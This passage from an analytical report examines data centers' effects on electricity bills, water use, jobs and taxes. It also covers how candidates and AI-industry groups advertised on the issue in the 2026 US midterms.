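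The amount is also smaller than it sounds when spread over PJM's sales. At the rate of early 2026, PJM delivers about 810 million MWh a year. If customers across the region paid the full $4.3 billion in one year, it would add

$4.3 billion / 810 million MWh ≈ $5.30 per MWh.

Utilities recover such costs over decades, so the yearly charge for one year's projects is much lower. But utilities approve more projects each year, and the costs fall mostly on customers in a few areas. Virginia alone accounted for about $1.9 billion, according to NationofChange.

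Forecasts of future bills are much less certain. *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimates that an average family in the region will pay about $70 a month more by 2028 because of forecast data center growth. That is nearly eight times the $9 a month implied by the monitor's figure for early 2026. The $70 estimate rests on two doubtful assumptions, that demand will grow as PJM predicts and that nobody will change the market.

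### Why national studies disagree

The results of studies that look beyond PJM range from a small decrease in household prices to a small increase. The table converts these results into a yearly amount for a household that uses 10 MWh. Where a study gives only a percentage, the conversion uses the July 2026 average residential price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). The table also includes PJM and Texas figures for comparison.

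| Source | What it covers | Effect on price | Household using 10 MWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2015–2024 | −3.5% for each doubling of data center capacity | About $64 less |
| Nordqvist, on a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania paper | Selected utilities, centers added 2020–2025 | +$1.70 per MWh | $17 more |
| EconoTimes, on an MIT paper | US residential rates | +2.1% | About $38 more |
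| Beer and colleagues, on a Georgia Tech paper | Some US counties, 2010–2024 | +3.6% | About $66 more |
| Monitoring Analytics | PJM, first half of 2026, capacity costs only | +$11.11 per MWh (wholesale) | $111 more |
| Zhou and colleagues | Model of Texas in 2030, May to October | +1.64 cents per kWh | $16.40 more for each MWh used in those months |

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) is the only study to estimate a decrease in electricity prices. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that the power industry funds. Simply comparing states could mislead, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, so the researchers used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow those highways, so the plan partly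 predicts where companies built. If the plan has no other connection with electricity prices today, any price difference associated with it should come from the data centers.

That is a big "if". The model accounts for population and economic output, but highways may also have influenced which industries a state has or how spread out its homes are, and both could affect the price of power. The highway plan also predicts data center locations only weakly over the full period. The 95% confidence interval runs from −12.1% to −1.4%, and simpler comparisons within states or regions found almost no effect. The 3.5% is itself slightly too high for a literal doubling, because the paper's coefficient of −0.035 implies

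1 − 2^(−0.035) ≈ 2.4%.

The result is better evidence against a large national price increase before 2025 than it is for a decrease.

Timing explains much of the disagreement. The study's data end in 2024, while PJM's first very high capacity price did not reach customers until June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines, transformers and other equipment could reverse their result. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that residential prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025.

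Two working papers from the fall of 2026 found that data centers raised electricity prices slightly. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that, at the utilities studied by Harvard and University of Pennsylvania researchers, data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per MWh and industrial prices by $5.40 per MWh. *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a somewhat larger effect. Either would be a small part of the 29% rise in average US electricity prices between 2019 and 2025.

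The area a study covers also affects what it can detect. A state average can hide a local increase, and a county comparison can miss costs that a utility spreads over many counties. Georgia Tech researchers compared counties before and after their first data center and found a 3.6% increase in residential electricity prices, but only in counties that share their utility with few others. Elsewhere the effect was weaker or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Beer and colleagues note that the median data center in that study drew only 10 megawatts, so the study provides little evidence about today's large projects.

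*Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025), a presentation by a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory researcher, sums up the likely effect as "It could go either way". Researchers at the laboratory found that average prices generally fell in the states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2025, except in PJM. California and New York had some of the largest price increases while their demand fell, and wildfire costs explain much of California's increase. These comparisons do not prove that demand growth lowers prices, and prices in Virginia and Texas rose faster than inflation in 2025.

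Individual bills are even harder to interpret. One resident of Oneonta, New York, said at a public event in August that his bill had risen from $250 in October 2025 to $529 in July 2026, and blamed data centers. The comparison cannot show what caused the increase, because the two months differ in weather and he may have used far more power in July.

The industry argues that data centers often pay more than it costs to serve them. In a study that Amazon funded, E3 found an average surplus of $3.4 million a year for each Amazon site it examined. For the utility in the earlier example, a surplus of that size would save the household about $3.40 a year. In a study for the Virginia legislature's audit commission, E3 also found no sign that households in the state had subsidized data centers. That finding concerns how the utility divides its costs among customers, so households could still be paying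 more if data centers have raised the total cost.

Data centers' effect on electricity bills could grow as they use more power. Marshall (2026) reports in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* that Berkeley Lab projects data centers will use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, which would make them responsible for more than 40% of the growth in demand over five years. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled the effect of building all 371 announced projects in Texas, which would draw 38.9 gigawatts. In the main case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, about two-thirds of it from wholesale prices and one-third from transmission charges.

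The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants next to the data centers. Cutting demand to a quarter of the announced total only lowered the wholesale part of the increase from 1.12 cents to 0.67 cents. Zhou and colleagues' results therefore suggest that Texans could still see a noticeable effect even if most of the projects never open.

Utilities and regulators have started to write special rates for very large customers, with minimum payments, long contracts and exit fees. Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 such rates since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. These rates can protect households from paying for a power line that a data center doesn't use. They offer less protection against increases in wholesale prices, which rise for everyone when supply is short. Few have been tested in practice.

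Evidence from some places, most clearly PJM, supports the belief that data centers raise electricity bills. Nationally, the evidence points to a small effect so far, and possibly none before 2025.

### Water use nationally and in one Iowa town

Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which does not return to the local supply. The power plants that serve them, sometimes far away, often use water for cooling too. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report on data center energy use estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion more.

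Data centers' direct use of 17 billion gallons a year for cooling is about 47 million gallons a day. That equals just over 0.1% of the roughly 39 billion gallons a day that public water systems withdrew in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. The indirect use, from generating electricity, is 12 times as large, but it is spread across many rivers and reservoirs and depends on the type of power plant. Wind and solar farms need almost no water. For someone worried about a town's wells, the direct figure is more relevant.

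Averages are of little use for judging the effects on a particular town. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centers' use of cooling water is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". A large campus can strain a small city's water system even if the country has plenty of water.

Microsoft's cluster of data centers in West Des Moines, Iowa, whose consumption figures featured in the 2025 survey experiment, used 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022. That is about 370,000 gallons a day, as much as roughly 1,200 households using 300 gallons each. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that this was about 6% of all the water used in the district that month. The local utility said it would consider further data centers only if they could greatly reduce their peak use.

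Six percent is not a crisis, but it is more of a problem because evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when residents also use the most. A water system has to be big enough for its busiest days. The same volume would matter less in winter or in a city with spare capacity.

The industry says newer designs recirculate their water or cool with air. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found in its 2024 report *Data Centers in Virginia* that most data centers in the state used no more water than a large office building, although a few used much more. Air cooling saves water on site but generally takes more electricity, which can increase water use at power plants and add to demand on the grid.

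The fear that data centers will use up scarce water is supported only in some places, depending on the cooling system, the size of the site and how much water the town has to spare on a hot day. The evidence does not support the claim that they are draining the country's water.

### Construction work, permanent jobs and tax breaks

Data centers create most of their jobs before they open. The Virginia commission reported that about 1,500 people may work on a site at the height of construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months for one building. Once it opens, about 50 people work full-time in a typical 250,000-square-foot building, roughly half of them for contractors.

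Where companies keep building, construction work can last much longer than any one project. The commission estimated that the industry supported about 74,000 jobs a year across Virginia, including jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. Most of these jobs came from construction. A rural county with a single project cannot expect the same lasting employment, partly because specialized crews may travel in from elsewhere and leave when they finish.

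Many states give up tax revenue to attract these projects, usually by exempting servers and other equipment from sales tax. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, cites state estimates of $2.5 billion in lost revenue in a single year in Georgia, $1.6 billion in Virginia and $1 billion in Texas, NationofChange reports. Dividing Virginia's loss by the 74,000 jobs gives

$1.6 billion / 74,000 ≈ $21,600 per job per year.

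This figure is rough because the two numbers cover different years and the jobs include temporary ones. The cost per job looks much higher if only permanent jobs are counted. For example, if a $2 billion data center contained $1.2 billion of equipment in a state with a 6% sales tax, the exemption would be worth $72 million, or $1.44 million for each of 50 permanent jobs. Companies also replace servers every few years, so they can claim the exemption again.

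Supporters of the exemptions argue that a state loses nothing on a data center that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. In 2019 the Virginia commission estimated that about 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to the state without it, which gives the argument some support. If the estimate is right, Virginia would never have collected most of the revenue counted as lost. But the estimate is hard to check, and it covers only Virginia, at a time when the state had fewer competitors. Once most states offer the same exemption, it no longer gives any state much of an advantage, even though each still forgoes the tax.

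Data centers can also affect state and local budgets very differently. The state gives up sales tax, while the county may collect property tax on the building and its equipment for as long as the center operates. This helps explain why a county board and a state legislature could reach opposite conclusions about the same project. People who told Pew that data centers were good for local tax revenue may well be right about their own county, unless it has also granted a tax break.

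The measurements support the belief that data centers bring construction work, but not that they bring many lasting jobs. They also don't support the view, held by about a quarter of adults by August, that data centers are mostly bad for local jobs. Fifty lasting jobs are few for a $2 billion building, but they are still a gain unless the data center takes the place of something that would have employed more people.

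## How candidates of both parties advertised on data centers

Campaign ads on data centers focused on electricity bills, the most common worry in the polls. Nearly all the ads were critical, whichever party paid for them. By the end of August the two parties seemed to have spent about the same amount on the subject, largely because of one Republican primary, but in the general election Democrats spent five times as much as Republicans.

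### What the spending records include

NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) analyzed records from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. From January through August, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate. Of that, more than $22 million supported Republicans and more than $21 million supported Democrats. Mentions grew from a handful in January to 62 in June and about 164 in August.

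More than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where the race for governor had the highest spending of any race, at $12.8 million on nine ads. Six of the nine opposed Burt Jones, the Republican lieutenant governor, who lost his party's nomination in a June runoff to the health care billionaire Rick Jackson. The ads mentioned data centers mainly to suggest that Jones was corrupt, so this spending is weak evidence of how Republicans planned to campaign against Democrats.

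Georgia accounted for about 30% of the total, or $13.5 million. If Republicans spent at least $11 million of that, then outside Georgia they had spent at most about $11 million and Democrats at least $18 million. Democrats also ran 127 different ads to the Republicans' 67, and ran them in more states.

AdImpact's own count from the same period is much smaller. Its staff review each ad and tag it with up to three political issues. According to AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026), the broadcast ads tagged with data centers had cost $7.6 million by late August, with Democrats paying for about 73% and Republicans for 26%. NPR included any ad that mentioned data centers, even if it was mostly about something else. The Georgia ads may have accounted for much of the difference, since an ad about corruption could mention data centers even if they weren't one of its main issues.

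A third count, by the public affairs firm Absecon Group, covers campaign ads on Meta's and Google's platforms (Greenwood 2026, *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*). It found 717 campaigns, from Senate to city council, that had mentioned data centers. Of the 685 that took a clear stance, 636 criticized data centers or called for more regulation, and 10 defended them.

These campaigns spent an estimated $3.26 million in total, and most spent less than $500 each. The five biggest spenders accounted for 43% of the money. The Absecon count is therefore better evidence of how many candidates took up the subject than of how often voters saw it. Greenwood breaks down all 717 campaigns as 342 Democratic, 236 Republican and 58 other, but these figures add up to 636, the number of critical campaigns. If the breakdown covers only the critical campaigns, 37% of them were Republican.

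Three days before the election, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported AdImpact's final count of spending on ads about data centers. In the general election alone, Democrats had spent $140 million, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | January–August | Ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate | Over $45 million | Over $21 million | Over $22 million |
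| AdImpact | January to late August | Broadcast ads tagged with data centers as an issue | $7.6 million | About $5.5 million | About $2 million |
| Greenwood, on Absecon | 2026, published Sept. 28 | Campaigns' own ads on Meta and Google platforms | $3.26 million | – | – |
| Otterbein and Thompson | General election, to late October | Data center ads by campaigns and outside groups | $173 million | $140 million | $28 million |

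Adding these totals would count some ads more than once. The $7.6 million probably falls largely within NPR's $45 million, and some summer ads may be in both NPR's total and the $173 million. NPR doesn't separate television from online ads, so its figure could also include some of the spending Absecon found. NPR also left out state legislative and local races, while Absecon left out television and outside groups.

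Leaving out local races can miss substantial ad spending. Otterbein and Thompson describe a state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs with more than $4 million in data center ads, split about evenly between the parties. Residents there had fought a planned cluster of data centers.

About $95 million of the $173 million spent on data center ads, more than half, went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. The $173 million was only about 1.5% of national political ad spending for the midterms, which AdImpact's *Election Day Insights Center* (2026) puts at $11.87 billion.

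AdImpact told Axios that it could not identify any commercial that openly argued for data centers. This is surprising because AdImpact had found one in August, from the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas, and the AI industry had already announced its own campaign. AdImpact's election totals may leave out issue ads that don't mention a candidate.

### What the ads told voters

In Texas, an ad for Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, opened with someone asking a chatbot, "Why is my electric bill going up?" The chatbot blamed data centers and the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026). In Wisconsin, the group Believe in Wisconsin spent $634,795 in August on an ad promising that David Crowley, the Democratic nominee for governor, would keep data centers from "making your energy bills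 skyrocket".

Republicans made the same argument in their ads. Byron Donalds, the party's nominee for governor of Florida, promised in an ad to protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates and make everything else more expensive". His political committee paid more than $2.5 million to air it, NPR reports. Tom Barrett, a Republican congressman from Michigan, told voters he had stood up to his party and voted against giving tax dollars to data centers.

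In some races the candidates accused each other of being too friendly to the industry. In a Wisconsin ad, Republican Tom Tiffany called his opponent "Data center David Crowley", blamed him for keeping tax incentives, and warned of dry lakes and paved farms. The ad included a clip of Crowley praising data centers, though Tiffany had called them "exciting new technology" a few months earlier. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, called his opponent, Stacy Garrity, the "number one fan of data centers". Garrity ran an ad blaming him for "data centers in our backyards", but her campaign could afford far less airtime.

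Many of the ads connected tax breaks with electricity bills. Marcy Kaptur, a Democratic congresswoman from Ohio, attacked her opponent for approving $2 billion more for data centers and said "their massive usage is driving rates up even more". But a sales tax exemption reduces state revenue, and it raises electricity bills only if it attracts data centers that push up the cost of power. In PJM, the regional grid that includes Ohio, data centers in other states could have raised the same bills anyway.

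### The Ohio Senate race

Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator, made data centers a central issue in his campaign against Jon Husted, the Republican who had replaced JD Vance in the Senate in January 2025. Husted was easy to attack on the issue because he had encouraged data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor and supported their tax breaks. *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio’s Elections?* (Downs, 2026) reports that Brown's ads called Husted "the face of data centers", a phrase Cleveland.com had used in March.

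By late August Brown had spent $2.4 million on broadcast ads tagged as being about data centers, more than any other advertiser. He also spent the most on online ads in Absecon's count, at $437,238, or 13% of the total. WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried* quotes one of his three television ads on the subject, which claimed that Husted had "force-fed the massive energy-sucking facilities" to Ohio. The station found that the ads were accurate in saying Husted had helped bring data centers to the state.

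Another claim was much less plausible. NPR reports that Brown's supporters accused Husted of causing electric bills "to spike by thousands of dollars". At the average US price, a household that uses 10 MWh a year pays about $1,830 for electricity, so its annual bill can't have risen by thousands. Ohio is in PJM, where, by the market monitor's figures, data centers' effect on capacity prices added about $111 a year for such a household. Other effects would add to that, but not enough to approach the ad's figure.

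Husted aired no ads on data centers. After Brown's ads began, Husted introduced a Senate bill meant to make data center companies pay for their own power. He denied changing his position, and he had argued in February that the companies should produce their own electricity and recycle their water. His campaign and an allied super PAC, the Senate Leadership Fund, pointed out that Brown had supported data centers in 2015.

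On August 18 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign organization of Senate Republicans, sent leading AI companies a one-page memo about the race, titled "Ohio Data Center Risk". Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) published parts of it the next day. The NRSC called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and said Brown had chosen the subject "because it works".

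The memo argued that campaigns could not repair the image of a whole industry, so the companies had to explain who benefits from a data center, who pays for it and why a town should want one. It predicted that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one".

The committee had a reason to overstate the problem, because it wanted the industry to spend money on a race Republicans were in danger of losing. It called the race a dead heat, though a Fox News poll from the previous week had Brown ahead by eight points. The memo shows what Republican strategists told potential funders, and perhaps what they believed, but not whether Brown's ads had won him votes, since he could have been ahead for other reasons.

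The memo also recommended that Republican candidates support data centers only where local voters approve them and the companies pay for their own power and water. According to the committee, voters preferred such a candidate "by overwhelming margins" to a Democrat who would stop all construction and so make America lose the AI race to China. The comparison favored the Republican, since it described only the Democrat's policy as a danger to the country. It also didn't describe Brown's position very well. His spokesperson told Downs that Ohioans should decide whether their community gets a data center, which is close to the position the memo recommended for Republicans.

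Democrats used the leaked memo to raise money. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that one Republican operative complained that the NRSC and other groups had spent months collecting money from technology companies without using it to help candidates under attack. Otterbein and Thompson report that by the end of October, Democrats had spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in Ohio and Republicans had spent nothing. The $28 million appears to cover all races in the state, which also had a close contest for governor.

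### Trump's support and the Republicans who ran against data centers

President Trump was the best-known defender of data centers, which he considered necessary for beating China in AI. His administration had responded to concern about bills by asking companies to sign the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, but he thought towns should welcome the projects. When Abbott called for a pause in Texas, Trump said the state would be making a mistake if it refused data centers because they "could be bigger than oil" (Goldenstein, 2026).

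On August 19, the day the memo became public, Trump conceded that data centers "could use a little public relations help" but said he would want one in his community if he were a governor or a mayor. In an interview that aired on August 23, he claimed that data centers were building their own power plants and so were not taking power from the grid, according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). That may become true of some new projects, but data centers already accounted for a large share of capacity costs on the PJM grid.

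Trump's sharpest attack came on August 31, when he wrote on Truth Social that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to be "backwards and poor". He warned that if Americans killed "the Golden Goose", they would have only themselves to blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026) reports that he also promised "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place". The tax promise is plausible for a county that collects property tax on a large site, but the jobs promise is implausible because a typical building employs about 50 people.

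Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reports that the post frustrated and confused some of his followers. It also came at a bad time for Republican candidates, several of whom had just changed their positions. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, had endorsed a one-year moratorium, although the NRSC memo presented a halt to construction as a Democratic idea that would help China. Abbott, who had once called Texas "the epicenter of AI development", wanted to end some tax incentives and had ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for an open House seat after running ads that promised to "stop data centers".

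Republican leaders mostly let candidates choose their own positions. Party officials told the Washington Examiner that the issue was too local for them to issue guidance for every district (*GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers*, 2026). Trump had said, "if a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me." But House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that a broad moratorium would be dangerous when he campaigned with Barrett in Michigan on August 18. Barrett began airing his ad about standing up to his party the next day.

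Trump changed his emphasis shortly before the election, urging companies on October 21 to "make deals" and pay communities or individual residents a "dividend" (Boggioni 2026, *Trump creates new problems for Republicans with overnight post on hot-button issue*). He claimed that very unpopular data centers had become popular once a company and a community reached a financial deal. The polls on tax cuts and rebates give that idea only mixed support. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Desperate Data Center Pivot* describes this as the message worried Republican candidates had been asking him for.

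Democrats also disagreed with one another. Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and David Jolly, Donalds' opponent in Florida, called for moratoriums, while Crowley wanted to leave the decision to local communities. Shapiro said in June 2025 that he was proud of a $20 billion Amazon investment in Pennsylvania. In August 2026 he signed an order imposing what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation". Unlike Republicans, however, Democrats did not have to answer for a president of their own party who was telling towns to accept data centers.

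### Why candidates advertised on an issue that few voters ranked first

Few voters named AI as a priority, and in late August AdImpact ranked data centers 43rd of the 78 issues it tracked in ads. But an issue that isn't a top priority for voters can still help a campaign in a close race if it changes a few votes. If 2% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin between them moves by four points.

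Data centers were promising for that purpose because they divided the opposing party's voters. In Annenberg's summer poll, 54% of Republicans opposed a data center in their area, so a Democrat who attacked one was agreeing with many Republican voters. Zac McCrary, a Democratic pollster, told the New York Times that the issue gave his party a rare chance in rural areas and small towns. Republicans could likewise use the issue against Democrats such as Crowley and Shapiro, who had welcomed the industry.

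The issue also gave campaigns a concrete way to talk about the cost of living, which voters ranked first. A candidate can more easily blame an opponent for signing a tax break or praising a project in a speech than for inflation in general. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that candidates were combining electricity rates, data centers and affordability into a single story. Olivia Davis, a spokeswoman for the Democratic Governors Association, gave NPR much the same reason for including data centers in paid ads.

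Michael Franz of the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, said the subject suited each party's usual themes. Democrats could bring in environmental concerns, and Republicans could present themselves as opponents of big corporations. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg thought data centers had also come to symbolize people's complaints about AI and the billionaires behind it. An ad about one data center could therefore appeal to voters who were mainly worried about something else.

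Governors' races drew about $32 million of the $45 million in NPR's count, compared with $8 million for House races and $5.3 million for Senate races. States have more say over data centers than Congress does, so candidates for governor could promise to act, while Senate candidates like Brown mostly had to attack their opponents' records.

Opposing data centers was also a fairly safe position, since in most polls only a minority supported having one nearby. That helps explain why so many small campaigns spent a few hundred dollars criticizing them online, and it may also explain why Republicans spoke against data centers more readily than they paid for ads. Brookings cites a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, in which both parties turned negative and Republicans were more critical. Republican candidates could side with voters in a post for free, while a large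 television campaign would have drawn more attention to an issue on which their own president disagreed with those voters.

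## The AI industry's advertising campaigns and the reasons for them

While candidates of both parties attacked data centers, the industry ran ads defending them. Most came from nonprofits that do not have to name their donors, and the ads did not mention candidates. Investors and executives with a stake in AI also gave well over $100 million to political groups that spent on candidates, often through ads that did not mention AI. Some of the same people backed both efforts, but the data center ads seem to have been aimed more at state and local decisions than at the November elections.

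### Build American AI's campaign

On August 31, Curi (2026) reported in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* that the advocacy group Build American AI would defend data centers in battleground states, starting with Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group had about $50 million in cash and planned to pay for ads, grassroots organizing, research, publicity and public education. Its message was that the country should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment.

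The $50 million was the group's bank balance, not the campaign's budget. Curi says only that the group planned to spend "millions of dollars", although some later reports treated the whole amount as committed. Even the full $50 million would have been less than a third of the $173 million that campaigns and outside groups spent on data center ads in the general election.

Build American AI, which now defends data centers, is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), Build American AI's original purpose was to run issue ads in favor of federal rather than state regulation of the technology. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, used to work for a Republican digital firm, according to Moore's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data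 Centers* (2026). He runs the group with a Democratic operative.

Build American AI's donors are mostly unknown because it is a 501(c)(4) group. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in FEC data that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by the fall of 2026, including $40 million to two affiliated super PACs, so it could have supplied at most about $12 million of Build American AI's $50 million. Reporters often describe the group as backed by Leading the Future's donors, which is plausible, but public records don't show how much any of them gave it.

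On August 31 the group also announced a new super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates who share its agenda and oppose those who do not. If Build American AI funds the super PAC, the original donors can stay undisclosed. Build American AI said it was focusing for now on the issue rather than on particular races.

### The Data Center Coalition's state groups

The other main campaign began earlier, in June 2024, when leaders of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, set up a nonprofit called Virginia Connects. NC Newsline reports that the nonprofit expanded to other states and then, in February 2026, changed its name to America Connects. By the summer it had groups in at least eight states: Virginia, Texas, Pennsylvania, Georgia, North Carolina, Ohio, Indiana and Oregon.

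Heatmap's *Inside the Data Center Lobby’s Quiet Ad Blitz* traced all of the local-sounding groups to the same nonprofit. Their websites were nearly identical and gave no contact information. The three people named in the nonprofit's corporate filing are also leaders of the coalition, including its president, Josh Levi. The coalition's members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

Levi told Heatmap that the money came from the data center "ecosystem generally", including developers and their suppliers, but would not say how much there was. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) records show part of the television spending. In about a month, North Carolina Connects bought 747 spots for $367,272, including 189 on Fox News. By comparison, the Data Center Coalition itself, the industry's main trade group, spent a little over $250,000 on advertising in all of 2024, according to *Pro-data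 center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (Baumhardt, 2026).

The FCC records also showed television spending in Virginia and Pennsylvania, but none yet in Oregon, Ohio or Indiana. Ads in five states had received nearly 54 million YouTube views by early September, according to Moore. Those views can include repeat views by the same person and views that advertisers paid for, so the total is not a count of individual viewers.

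These commercials were on television by July, but they named no candidate, which may be why AdImpact's election count missed them.

Individual companies had also advertised. Common Dreams reports that Meta spent at least $5 million in a month on national television ads about its investment in infrastructure and jobs, which presented data centers as good for farm towns in Iowa and New Mexico. Candidates had recently won elections by campaigning against new data centers, and E&E News' *Data centers have a political problem* describes the industry's ads as an alarmed response to those results. Companies were therefore reacting to elections well before August 2026, though they weren't necessarily trying to help particular candidates.

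### What the ads told people about bills, water and jobs

A narrator in the Texas Connects ad says the taxes data centers pay "can lower your bills" and improve schools and roads. She adds that new technology lets data centers "consume minimal water while funding new power generation for everyone", and that they support high-paying jobs. The ad had more than 12 million views on YouTube when Heatmap wrote about it. Most of the campaign's videos appeared to be AI-generated, and none was labeled as such.

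In Oregon, a 30-second ad shows a family cooking, a nurse and a business owner while a narrator credits data centers with "unlocking a smarter power grid". It ends with the promise that data centers are "committed to paying their costs, so Oregon families don't". The North Carolina ads end with almost the same line.

Household bills can rise even if that promise is true, because a data center that pays for all its own power can still push up wholesale prices. The promise also doesn't mention taxes. Baumhardt cites reporting by The Oregonian that 11 data centers in Hillsboro, a suburb of Portland, would get property tax breaks this tax year averaging $294,000 per full-time worker. Juan Carlos Ordóñez of the Oregon Center for Public Policy, a left-leaning research group, argued that companies truly committed to paying their costs would not take hundreds of millions of dollars in such breaks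 each year.

The Texas ad's claim about water is fair for many newer data centers but not all. Its claim about taxes is more accurate for counties that collect property tax than for states that waive sales tax.

In a social media post about construction workers, Build American AI wrote that "their jobs are not temporary" (quoted in Ecarma, 2026, *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*). Ecarma objects that most of the jobs data centers directly create are temporary construction work, and that even large sites typically need fewer than 200 permanent employees. The two claims are partly about different things, since an electrician can have steady work for years by moving from site to site, even though each job is temporary.

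Many of the group's other ads were about AI policy. In some, it asked people to sign a letter to Congress calling for a "comprehensive national AI plan", with investment in the power grid and chipmaking. In an August ad, it warned, "When AI rules vary from state to state, innovation grinds to a halt." WIRED (2026) reports that the group had also supplied sample messages to social media influencers. In one, the influencer worries that China might get "personal data from me and my kids" if it wins the AI race.

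The group also claimed that "China-aligned networks" had helped fuel campaigns that stalled $23.6 billion in AI projects across 14 states. Ecarma calls the report behind this claim dubious. Even if some protests received such help, that would not explain why majorities opposed local data centers in nearly every national poll.

The investor Gavin Baker defended data centers without asking people to trust the companies. He published a six-part case on X, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other technology leaders shared. Baker argued that governments should require new projects to use closed-loop cooling and recycled water, Axios reports. He also pointed to special electricity rates as a way to make data centers pay for the new power plants and grid capacity they need. His best example of local benefits was Quincy, Washington, where data centers make up more than half of the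 property tax base. A town with one new data center can't count on the same result as Quincy or Loudoun County, Virginia.

### Super PAC spending on candidates

Leading the Future was the largest of the AI super PACs. It began in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly candidates of both parties, according to Fortune (2025). Its main backers were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Koltai puts the network's total funding at $125 million, from Brockman, his wife Anna, the firm and its founders. Ecarma gives $75.1 million, based on filings available in September. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) gave "over $100 million" in June, possibly because that figure included pledges.

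Leading the Future funds most of its ads through two other super PACs. It gave $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In a complaint to the FEC, the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, alleged that the two super PACs were hiding which firms made their ads. By early May, each had sent more than 90% of its spending to one of two Delaware companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The FEC could not act on the complaint during the campaign because it had no quorum.

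The rival network, Public First (not the polling firm of the same name), favors more regulation of AI. Its central group is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that has received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic. Koltai found that the group had passed $24.3 million to three super PACs: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, for Democratic candidates; $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, for Republicans; and $1 million to Public First PAC, which works with both parties.

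*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations to Public First Action could not be used on elections. The group could have funded its super PACs without breaking that condition. In April, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported that the group had more than $50 million on hand. Anthropic, its only disclosed donor, had given $20 million by then, so at least $30 million must have come from other donors, which is more than the super PACs received. But a donation that covers a group's other expenses frees its remaining money for elections, so Anthropic's support is still relevant to the campaign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the network.

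| Organization | Type | What it paid for | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) group | Issue ads for data centers and national AI rules | About $50 million in hand on August 31, mostly from unknown donors |
| America Connects | Nonprofit | Issue ads for data centers in at least eight states | Data center companies and suppliers, amounts unknown |
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Candidates who favor light AI regulation, through Think Big and American Mission | $125 million, from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders |
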